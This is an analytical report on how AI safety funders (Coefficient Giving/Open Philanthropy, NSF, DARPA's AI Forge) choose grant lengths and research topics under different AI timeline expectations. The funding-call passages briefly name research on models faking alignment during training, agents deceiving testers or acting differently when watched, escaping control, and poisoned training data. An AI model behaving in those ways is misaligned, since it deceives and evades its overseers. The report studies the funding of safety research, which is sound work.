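The calls may be a poor guide to how Coefficient Giving spends most of its money, because it gives its largest grants to organisations it already knows. This is slow to check because the public list of Open Philanthropy grants has columns for the title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, but not for the grant's length, which appears only in some grants' descriptions.

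A small sample comes from two places. One is Coefficient Giving's 2026 post about scaling up its work, which gives the size of four AI safety grants. The other is the text of a 2025 grant, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Three of the five have a stated term:

- FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received $28.7 million over three years in September 2025.
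- Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, under a grant that Coefficient Giving's staff recommended in 2026.
- Epoch AI's $68 million renewal, also from 2026, covers three years.

The $160 million for Resolution and a $10 million grant to start a mathematicians' institute have no stated term.

Three grants are far too few to show a trend. Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and only one of them is in the sample. The sample includes no grants from the funder's early years for comparison. It also leans towards very large grants, because Coefficient Giving chose the examples in its post to show how much it was expanding.

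A three-year commitment is still notable from a funder with short timelines, although organisations need time to expand. A grant's length doesn't show how long the grantee must wait for more money. FAR.AI, for example, received its three-year grant only five months after the same funder had last supported it.

### Do public funders give longer grants?

As a group, the public and other non-EA funders don't give longer grants than effective-altruist funders. NSF's four years is the longest term any of these funders offered, but the next longest from a public body is ARIA's 30 months, which depended on passing a review after 12 months. Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving have both made grants of up to three years. AISI's four to six months for projects it paid for directly would be short even by Open Philanthropy's standards, and AI Forge's one-year limit matches the low end of Open Philanthropy's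 typical governance grants.

The claim holds up better for American university research. In 2023, a professor supporting a doctoral student could ask NSF for three or four years of funding, while in 2025 they could typically expect no more than two years from Open Philanthropy for a single project. But Open Philanthropy, as NSF's partner, helped to create Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the best example of a public programme with a long time horizon.

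## What effective-altruist funders support, including their long academic bets

A grant's length doesn't show what kind of work it pays for, since a two-year grant could fund quick experiments or mathematics. Coefficient Giving's spending and calls for proposals give a better idea of what it wants to fund. It has funded AI safety since 2015, long enough for some of its slower projects to have a track record.

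### How much it spends, and on what

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Field-building means training people and starting organisations so that more researchers work on a problem. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, and it expects the year's total to pass $1 billion. The other EA funders give far less, so Coefficient Giving's choices largely determine what EA money supports.

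Technical research accounts for only part of these totals. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If both sets of figures define their categories the same way, technical safety's share of the wider total rose from 27% to 45%.

Transformer made a narrower count and found only about $12 million for technical projects on alignment and oversight in 2024. That is about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical safety, and 7% of the wider total. Its support for alignment research could therefore look generous or stingy next to a government programme's, depending on which figure is used.

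None of the figures separates quick work from slow work. Field-building, for example, includes both teaching students, which is slow, and helping experienced engineers change jobs, which is fairly quick.

### What shorter timelines have changed

Coefficient Giving's staff openly expect transformative AI soon. In a hiring announcement, Coefficient Giving (2026) wrote that there are "quite plausibly only a few years" to prepare. Its head of AI grantmaking cites coding agents and AI companies' revenue growth, among other things. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was slower to accept this view. He wrote in his letter that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had.

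Coefficient Giving has made it easier to approve grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Its grants have also become larger. Most of the grants over $20 million from its teams working on global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, date from 2026.

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving said that as its timelines shortened, it had also put more effort into finding gaps in the field, recruiting founders to create organisations that fill them, and helping those founders start quickly. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and it closed an open call, probably the one on AI governance, to make room for this work. Its technical team still considers unsolicited proposals. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with that team in which a trainee would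 assess proposals and help to write a future call.

The projects that Coefficient Giving wants someone to start show its staff's own priorities, because staff chose them without waiting to see who applied. They include a scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better technology for monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out as they work. All three could plausibly be useful within a year or two.

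Short timelines are only one reason for the change. Berger's letter says that by early 2025 more capable models had made experiments on AI safety more productive. The field was now limited more by money and people than by a shortage of useful lines of research. Even a funder that expected transformative AI in 2060 would have had reason to pay for more experiments in early 2025.

Only part of Coefficient Giving's AI work is a bet on short timelines. Its Short Timelines Special Projects team is one of several AI teams, and Berger describes the overall approach as diversified, with a preference for work that seems good in many different futures.

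The head of AI grantmaking says that most of the work would be worth doing under long timelines too, but a patient funder might still choose other grants first. In the payoff-lag model, the quick project scores higher with a 15-year median timeline than with a 3-year one, yet the funder with the longer median still prefers the slow project.

### The 2025 call for technical research

The best single guide to the funder's technical priorities is the call for proposals it published in 2025, when it was still named Open Philanthropy. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five groups, marked eight as favourites and warned that proposals in three other areas would have to meet a high standard.

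| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems to find their failures, and building better defences | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Using or understanding the internal workings of models | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Theory and estimation methods for predicting how models will behave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
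| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Six of the eight favourites are in the first two groups, which consist mostly of experiments on existing language models. One favourite is finding inputs that make a model do things its developers clearly tried to prevent. Another is control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would still work if the AI were trying to get round them.

The three areas with a high bar were designing new kinds of language model that are easier to understand, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots" (entirely new ways to align AI that is far more capable than people). Most of these projects would probably take longer than an experiment on an existing model.

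This portfolio may reflect a desire for quick results, but there are at least two other explanations. Open Philanthropy said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well, and it did not claim to have found the most important ones. New theoretical agendas are also hard for any funder to judge. Open Philanthropy had struggled for years to assess the theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of its grantees, so it would be natural for it to set a high bar for such work.

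The call also invited slower work. One of its two stated motivations was to find techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems, and Open Philanthropy thought this would require fundamental research. The call asked for theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly from their training. It also offered start-up money to new professors, whose labs would take years to build.

### The early academic bets

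When Open Philanthropy began giving to AI safety in 2015, very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. Berger recalls that it mainly supported research centres and ways of bringing people into the field, and let them explore. Open Philanthropy wrote in its explanation of its fellowship for doctoral students that it saw "a reasonable chance" that AI much more capable than any person would arrive "in the next few decades".

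Its early grants were close to what Ord had recommended for long timelines.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, launch | 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 years |
| Five classes of doctoral fellows | 2018 to 2022 | $8.6 million | 5 years each |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2019 | $2.7 million | 2 years |
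| Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | 2019 | $1.1 million | 3 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2020 | $7.7 million | 2 years |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | 2021 | $12 million | 5 years |

The five-year grants were longer than anything in the calls compared earlier, including NSF's four years. So an EA funder was making some of the longest commitments in AI safety before most of the public programmes existed. The amounts were small by the funder's present standards, though. The table totals about $41 million, roughly a quarter of Resolution's 2026 grant.

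#### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the centre. Possible research topics included how an AI system could learn what people value by watching them, and how it should handle their inconsistency.

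Open Philanthropy mainly hoped the centre would help establish the field. It expected a well-funded group at a major university to draw in researchers and make AI safety a normal part of computer science. It also thought long-term support would help Russell recruit.

When the staff made the grant, they recorded a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. The centre could have met both conditions without producing any technique that made an AI system safer.

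Open Philanthropy added two smaller grants in 2019 and renewed its support for another five years in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the renewal at $11,955,246, more than twice the original grant, to expand research and student training.

There is some evidence that the centre brought people into the field. Open Philanthropy (2022) profiled the eleven doctoral students it chose for its fellowship that year. Three had been interns or researchers at the centre, and Russell and another founding member were supervising a fourth. This evidence is partly circular, because Open Philanthropy chose both the centre and the students.

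DARPA had also given Russell about $280,000, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, about $1.5 million over ten years. Leverhulme's term was twice as long as Open Philanthropy's, but it provided only about $150,000 a year, compared with Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million. Russell told Open Philanthropy that he would not announce a new centre without substantial extra funding, so ten years of modest support was apparently not enough to start one. He had also applied to NSF for a much larger grant, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result.

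#### Professors and doctoral students

Open Philanthropy also supported individual professors. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reproduces the description of a three-year, $1,111,000 grant to Berkeley for work led by Jacob Steinhardt. The money was for students working on topics such as making machine learning more robust and combining different people's preferences. The start-up packages in the 2025 call show that Open Philanthropy was still interested in building academic groups six years later.

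Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship was a longer commitment. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised up to five years of support, with possible renewal, covering tuition, fees and a stipend of $40,000 a year. Fellows did not have to follow an agenda set by the funder. Open Philanthropy wanted them to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable and to form a community with like-minded students.

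Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) names a first class of seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) names eight, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) names ten. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) names four, chosen from 397 applicants. Eleven students in 2022 brought the total to 40, at an average cost to Open Philanthropy of about $215,000 each. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, paid half the cost of five of them.

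Some of this research appeared within about a year, although the grants run for five. Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, both in the 2022 class, helped to write a 2023 paper on the limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's judgements. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists it among the results, along with a long series of papers from the lab of Zhijing Jin, another member of the 2022 class who is now an assistant professor in Toronto.

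The 2022 class is the most recent that Open Philanthropy lists. If the fellowship ended then, it ended well before the shortening of timelines that the funder described in 2026, so it may have ended for another reason. The Future of Life Institute continued its own five-year fellowships but will not take applications in autumn 2026, while it reconsiders their direction. Students who applied then would typically start in 2027 and finish in 2032. The institute has not cited short AI timelines as its reason, though a funder that expected transformative AI within a few years would have good reason to stop.

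#### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a riskier bet. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its theoretical approach. The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, enough to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason for the increase was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but it now thought MIRI had a real chance of producing something extremely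 valuable, partly because MIRI's approach was so different from everyone else's.

In the payoff-lag model, this amounts to raising the value of project B. Open Philanthropy did not need to change its timelines or even think that MIRI would probably succeed.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years in 2019, and MIRI (2020) announced a new two-year grant of $7.7 million, its largest up to that time. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, this covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years. Yet Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against MIRI much as it had before, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020). It set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee.

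So the funder was willing to support unusual theory for years despite doubting it. It is less clear whether such theory has made AI safer. When they announced Resolution, its founders claimed that none of the non-profits working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. They had an interest in saying so, because they were explaining why the field needed another organisation.

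#### A small grant that grew

Berger's favourite example of a successful early bet is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy first supported it in 2019 with $250,000, when it was a side project run by students with links to Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

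Berger chose this example because it went well, and he discloses that his wife works there. A fair test would follow every small grant from 2019. Still, the example shows that field-building can be slow, since MATS needed years to reach its present size. He begins the discussion with an old remark that people underestimate what they can do in five or ten years, and wonders in a footnote whether this will remain true as AI speeds up.

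### Resolution

Resolution, originally called Sequent, brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Besides Geoffrey Irving, the founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a permanent post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. They hope to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

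Resolution's founders want better reasons to trust an AI system than good behaviour in tests. One possible reason is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough data and training time. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to find one. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then change real training methods to resemble the idealised ones as closely as possible.

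The founders want several kinds of theorist in one place, and debate, a form of scalable oversight, is an example of why. In a debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide who is right. Game theorists may show that the debate has a safe equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. But that result is useless if training never gets the systems to that equilibrium, and learning theorists are needed to tell whether it will.

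Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the research. Its founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and AI models' recent success in mathematics. They think theory is well suited to automation because a proof helps people distinguish real progress from work that only looks convincing. Experiments then provide a second check.

They also say this could fail because choosing which theorem to prove takes judgement, which current models have less of than the best human researchers, and mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch. They are not confident that automation will work in time, and accept that all of their research bets could fail. Even then, they hope to learn something, because evidence that alignment is hard would be worth publicising.

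Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Part of the base is for grants to other organisations. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution plans to raise money from others once it has shown that partly automated research works.

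### An institute for mathematicians

The second large grant for theory went to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Twelve days after first speaking with him, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

As with Russell's centre at Berkeley, the funder chose an eminent academic who could make AI safety respectable in an established discipline. But a centre that trains doctoral students has to wait several years for them to become independent researchers. If the institute can persuade leading mathematicians to come, it could produce useful work sooner, because they already know how to do research and mainly need to learn a new subject.

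### Long-horizon bets, or bets on faster theory?

Resolution is planning for a short horizon, although its subject makes it look like a long-term investment. Its founders believe that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and they discuss how difficult it would be to change frontier AI within two or three years. They want their researchers in one organisation because separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would have time for only a few exchanges. They also plan to take ideas from agendas with long-term goals and apply them to the language models that companies already use.

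The bet is that AI will shorten the time before theoretical research becomes useful. This fits the prediction that a funder that expects advanced AI soon will still support theory if it expects AI to speed up the research.

A patient funder might well support the same people, but it would have less reason to buy so much computing power now, because it could wait for better models to do the same research. It would also have more reason to train beginners, whereas Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and would like others to create positions for them.

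Even so, the grant doesn't clearly show how short timelines change what a funder supports, because the progress that made funders expect transformative AI sooner also made automated mathematics practical. A funder whose timelines hadn't changed might have become more interested in theory at the same time. If timelines turn out to be long and automation disappoints, Resolution could presumably continue as a more conventional theory institute.

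Tsimerman's institute is harder to classify, because bringing established mathematicians into AI safety would help if transformative AI arrived in 2030 and would probably help more if it arrived in 2045.

### Critics and the funder's replies

When Coefficient Giving advertised for more grantmakers in May 2026, it warned that each unfilled post usually meant millions of dollars would sit in an account for another year. A commenter who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to make its grant decisions, and he asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving can't do the same.

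Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can have unmet funding needs for several reasons. The organisation may want money from other sources, or its next project may be worthwhile but weaker than the alternatives. Coefficient Giving may also have funded it too recently to look again, or may still have it in a queue. The funder added that the new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and creating organisations, which takes more knowledge than assessing applications.

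This shortage of staff may also explain the move from students to large organisations, since a funder with plenty of money and few grantmakers would prefer large grants to single organisations whatever it believed about AI. For the 2021 fellowship, Open Philanthropy had to handle 397 applications to award $1 million. With Resolution, it committed 160 times as much to one organisation in six weeks.

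Other commenters objected to who was making the decisions. One pointed out that the early-career hires the funder cited as successes had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Another thought the funder's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted the funder, before recruiting more talent, to reflect publicly on what had gone wrong.

The complaint most relevant to time horizons came from someone who offered expertise in human intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent, partly so they can solve problems like alignment). He said it was a second or third priority for many AI safety leaders. He had asked a couple of people whether it was worth applying to be a grantmaker in that area, and got no answer.

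Two unanswered messages are too little evidence to establish a funder's policy. But most ways of making people more intelligent would probably take decades to affect research, and AI could do little to speed up a child's growth. The payoff-lag model predicts that a funder with short timelines will neglect this kind of work, even while it spends heavily on mathematics.

Braun complains that AI safety funding is biased against ambitious research. The size of Resolution's grant now makes that claim harder to defend where senior scientists are concerned, but it may still be true for students with unusual ideas. Open Philanthropy once gave such students five years to pursue their ideas, while its successor now focuses mostly on people who can start immediately.

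## What national science agencies asked for and funded

In 2023, Open Philanthropy helped to pay for an NSF safety programme that excluded defence against attackers. In Open Philanthropy's own 2025 call, four of the eight preferred research areas were about attacking AI systems or building better defences. NSF was concerned mainly with accidents, and most of the projects it chose were about physical systems such as vehicles, robots and power grids. The difference between the two programmes has little to do with how long the research takes.

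### What NSF meant by safety

NSF published its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine learning components. NSF gave examples from medicine, criminal justice, finance and transport, and also allowed work on general-purpose models that people later adapt to many uses. It wanted to prevent both obvious failures, such as crashes, and less visible ones, such as a model being too confident in unfamiliar conditions or competently pursuing an objective that nobody intended. Pursuit of unintended objectives is a central worry in alignment research.

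Every proposal had to state in plain English an end-to-end safety property, meaning one that covers the behaviour of the whole system and not just the accuracy of its machine learning component. For a hypothetical warehouse robot, the property might be that it never moves while a person is within half a metre. A camera that recognises people 99.9% of the time doesn't establish this, because the robot might still brake too slowly.

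Applicants also had to identify the assumptions about the environment under which the property holds. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second, people walk towards it at no more than 2 metres a second, and it needs one second to notice someone and stop. The gap can shrink by 3.5 metres in that second, so the robot is safe if it can detect people from 4 metres away. A child running at 4 metres a second would close the gap by 5.5 metres, and the guarantee would fail even though every component worked as designed.

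Finally, researchers needed a plan to validate their claims through simulation, prototypes and tests on real systems, which could be small-scale. For the larger projects, which could last up to four years, NSF would return a proposal without review unless the plan included an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. The longest grants therefore had the most practical requirement, which suggests that NSF did not offer four years to give theorists time to think.

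NSF accepted empirical evidence as well as mathematical proof, and conceded that guarantees for every possible input might be impossible. But it wanted methods that would apply beyond a single problem. It would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy and back up the explanation with rigorous evidence.

NSF excluded research on defence against adversaries and research that would make systems safer mainly by making them better at their ordinary tasks. It gave no reason for the first exclusion, but may have wanted to avoid overlap with its cybersecurity research.

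These rules suited control engineering better than chatbot research. Control engineers are used to describing a machine's surroundings and proving that it will stay within certain limits, but it is much harder to define unsafe behaviour for a chatbot or list the conditions it will meet.

### The first 11 projects

NSF chose 11 projects from the first deadline and gave them $10.9 million, or about $990,000 each. It had planned on nine awards and $10 million. Sorted by main topic, using NSF's own summaries, the projects look like this:

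| Main topic | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control, robotics and reinforcement learning | 7 | Princeton's supervisor, which monitors a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard's theory of how to keep systems like ChatGPT to their intended behaviour |
| Verification of autonomous systems | 1 | Safety assessments by the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University |
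| General machine learning | 1 | Wisconsin's methods for detecting data unlike anything in training |

Some projects could go in more than one row. One of the projects on reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) also uses formal methods, and one of the generative AI projects is about verifying safety constraints. At least three projects involve verification if we count it wherever it appears.

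Several of the projects could be useful fairly soon. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to find rare but realistic situations in which existing self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent the same failures. A car company could use the results within a year or two. Other projects are more general, such as one at the University of Illinois on safe learning for autonomous systems. Tucker, writing for the university, says it could affect transport, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure.

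Harvard's project is closest to the theory that Coefficient Giving now supports through Resolution. It is also the only one of the 11 with a time horizon in its title, which refers to generative AI safety in the "near and long term".

Michael Littman, a division director at NSF, described the programme's aim as an algorithm that "will hopefully learn to be better, rather than degrade" as it receives more data, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking organisation for government contractors.

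### The second round

The second deadline was in January 2024. At least three projects that were not in the first list belong to the programme, and a fourth probably does:

- George Mason University is testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers working on computer-controlled physical systems, gives its dates as October 2024 to September 2027.
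- A researcher at Georgia Tech received $400,000 to combine tools from control theory and formal methods, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.
- Two professors at the University of Illinois received $800,000 for work on language models, as Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports.
- Another Illinois team received $800,000 for work on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections. Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, refers only to an NSF "AI-Safety program", but the amount matches the limit for the smaller projects.

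The three known amounts add up to $2 million. If NSF spent the $10 million it had planned for this round, most of the money went to George Mason's project or to other projects. One of the four projects is about language models, which is a slightly higher share than the two out of 11 about generative AI, but the numbers are far too small to show a change in NSF's priorities.

The Illinois language-model project shows how "long-term" can mislead. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang want to measure false and inconsistent answers automatically, because human labellers are slow and often disagree. They then plan to retrain open models to make such answers less likely, and to improve closed models by adjusting the prompts. Zhao and Zhang call language-model safety "an important long-term research topic" and intended to ask NSF for more money when the grant ended. The topic is long-term because it will need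 attention for many years, but this project's benefits could come quickly, since developers could try the methods as soon as they work.

### Safety research elsewhere at NSF

A list of awards from one programme can also misrepresent what an agency funds. NSF separately gave $9 million to Northeastern University for a platform that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. People who study safety by looking inside models need that kind of access, although this isn't officially a safety project.

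If the first 11 awards were all the same size, about 18% of the money went to generative AI. Including the Northeastern grant would raise that share to 55%, so whether NSF's safety research appears to focus more on robots or on language models depends on that one grant.

On a smaller scale, NSF has also used a general programme for open-source software to support a framework for assessing how trustworthy language models are. Looking only at the NSF programme with "safe" in its name would miss work like this.

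### Open Philanthropy's part

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a quarter of the programme's planned $20 million. NSF managed the peer review and made the decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process, see the proposals and read anonymous reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. NSF would later share information with them from the researchers' progress reports.

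The awards therefore reflect the judgement of NSF and the reviewers it recruited, but it is harder to tell who shaped the scope of the call. NSF described the programme as building on "the joint goals" of all three organisations. The passage about systems that competently pursue unintended objectives might have come from Open Philanthropy or from NSF staff who had read the same research.

Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for academic research without controlling which projects were funded. Its $5 million was small compared with what it spends now, but almost as much as it had committed to launch Russell's centre at Berkeley.

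### Did the budget cuts reach these projects?

In its original call, NSF described the programme as running for the financial years 2023 and 2024, so it had planned only two rounds. NSF has since archived the programme, but this isn't evidence that the agency lost interest or ran out of money.

NSF's cuts and award terminations in 2025 and 2026 were a more serious threat, because many of the projects still had years to run. The call offered standard grants, which normally commit the full amount at the start, so a later budget cut would not automatically reduce them. NSF could still terminate a grant.

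In May 2025, NSF terminated its grants to Harvard en masse, most likely including the one for Harvard's work on generative AI. A federal judge ruled the cuts unlawful that September, so the grant may have been restored.

At least one other project seems to have survived. In April 2026, the commercial database GrantEngine still listed a project supported by the partnership with Open Philanthropy, with what is presumably an end date of 31 July 2027. The researchers are testing their methods on small autonomous cars. This listing is only weak evidence that the other projects survived, and a commercial database may be slow to record a termination.

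NSF also continued to make new awards for AI safety. Sijia Liu at Michigan State University received $268,000 to make AI systems safer and more reliable (Mroczek 2025, *CSE researchers add $1.16 million in new research*).

NSF's leadership also changed during the projects that kept their grants. Sethuraman Panchanathan was the director when NSF announced the first 11 projects. By July 2026, Brian Stone was "performing the duties of the NSF director", according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026). A researcher who won a four-year grant in the first round would still have been working on it under different leadership, with no third round to apply to. A public agency's time horizon depends on politics as well as on its own rules.

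### AI Forge

AI Forge, NSF's next programme with "safe and reliable AI" as a theme, is very different. NSF and DARPA announced it in June 2026 and run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency. It aims to make AI more reliable, understandable and secure for national security.

DARPA's *AI Forge* report argues that military and intelligence agencies need AI that can work in life-or-death situations, sometimes faster than people can supervise it. AI companies neglect many of the research problems this raises because solving them brings no immediate profit. The argument for filling this gap would apply whether transformative AI was five years away or fifty.

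The programme covers three areas. Interpretability research tries to make AI systems' behaviour understandable to people. Control research tries to ensure that systems reliably do what their operators intend, including when the operators can't trust the systems. Adversarial robustness research tries to keep systems working properly when someone attacks them. NSF had excluded adversarial robustness from its earlier programme.

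DARPA divides each area into five challenges. Many of them concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with some independence.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions | Build models that recognise when they are unsure and ask for guidance | Make models resilient to poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that emerge over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every component came from, including parts that AI wrote | Defend against attackers, including AI systems, that probe and adapt |
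| Produce reliable explanations automatically | Contain untrustworthy agents securely | Keep groups of agents working when an attacker controls some of them |
| Follow how agents form goals, plan and use tools | Correct agents while they are running | Protect systems that continue to learn after deployment |
| Evaluate AI-generated science, even when the AI knows more than the experts | Design tests that predict how agents will perform in real use | Develop credible measures of robustness |

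Much of this would fit in an EA funder's call for proposals. DARPA wants tests for deception, and worries that agents will behave differently once they learn they are being tested. It also wants ways to contain agents whose goals have diverged from their operators' intentions, which is close to the control evaluations that Open Philanthropy favoured in 2025. Users of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, reposted the programme manager's letter as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. They hoped the programme would help get alignment research into government and military use.

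DARPA's military purpose still affects its agenda. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data after deployment, which gives attackers a way to corrupt them. DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so researchers must make these systems secure, whereas an organisation concerned only with safety might ask whether to build them at all.

#### The companies' influence

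In America's AI Action Plan, published in 2025, the White House told DARPA to start a programme on the three areas. AI companies had no obvious role in choosing those areas, but they helped to choose the 15 challenges. In January 2026, representatives of eight leading AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, along with other officials, and agreed on the challenges. DARPA also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with the people who wrote it.

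This means the companies helped select the problems they are supposedly neglecting. They may know better than anyone which important questions their researchers have no time for. But they also have their own interests. DARPA tells them that taking part will give them access to academic talent, strengthen their credibility on national security and let them help shape how the government verifies AI systems. A company might not want to suggest a question whose answer could make its products harder to sell.

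#### How projects win funding

GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, describes the selection process in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per round, addressing a single challenge. Riverside Research, a research organisation, collects the abstracts and passes them to a governing council, which invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day. The council then chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their contracts.

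The projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. The budget limit in the first round was $1.5 million, including overheads, though proposals list computing costs separately. DARPA had mentioned $3 million as possible in its request for information. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to that request. In August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. So AI Forge had a detailed agenda but no awards yet to compare with it.

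DARPA plans to update the 15 challenges every six months because AI research changes so fast, and GovSignals expects new calls at about the same interval. A funder with short timelines might do something similar. Yet DARPA hopes the results of these one-year projects will help to define how the United States builds and trusts AI systems "for decades to come".

The length of US government AI projects varies, so the short ones do not reflect a general policy. In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced nine-month awards for using AI in science, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026). Around the same time, the US Army Research Office was funding a five-year, $7.5 million project on whether star-shaped brain cells could inspire new kinds of AI, according to Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI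 Intelligence*.

### What the missing proposals could change

A list of awards isn't enough to infer a funder's preferences, because it leaves out the rejected proposals. Two of the 11 projects NSF funded in its first round were on generative AI. To tell whether NSF favoured the subject, we would also need to know how many of the proposals it received were on it.

| Proposals on generative AI | Success rate for generative AI | Success rate for everything else |
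|---|---|---|
| 5 of 110 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 of 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 of 110 | 4% | 15% |

The same award list could therefore come from an agency that strongly favoured generative AI, one that was indifferent to it or one that avoided it. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell which is closest to the truth. Open Philanthropy, which had access to the proposals, could judge this much better.

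AI Forge will be even harder to interpret because each university can submit only one abstract. Administrators must first choose among their own researchers, and they may pass over a mathematician with a ten-year idea for a colleague with something to demonstrate in 12 months. DARPA would then never see the mathematician's idea.

The calls don't show what timelines the agencies expected either, because neither agency forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. NSF wanted "lasting impact" and gave no dates. DARPA expects AI systems to surpass human experts in some scientific fields, and wants people to keep control of more capable systems in future. That wording is compatible with expecting transformative AI in either 2030 or 2060.

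NSF's first 11 projects differ most clearly from Coefficient Giving's portfolio in the kind of harm they address. Coefficient Giving is mainly concerned with catastrophes caused by very capable AI. If it became convinced that transformative AI was 40 years away, it might fund more mathematicians and doctoral students, but it would still have little reason to fund better self-driving software.

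## What Schmidt Sciences asked for and funded

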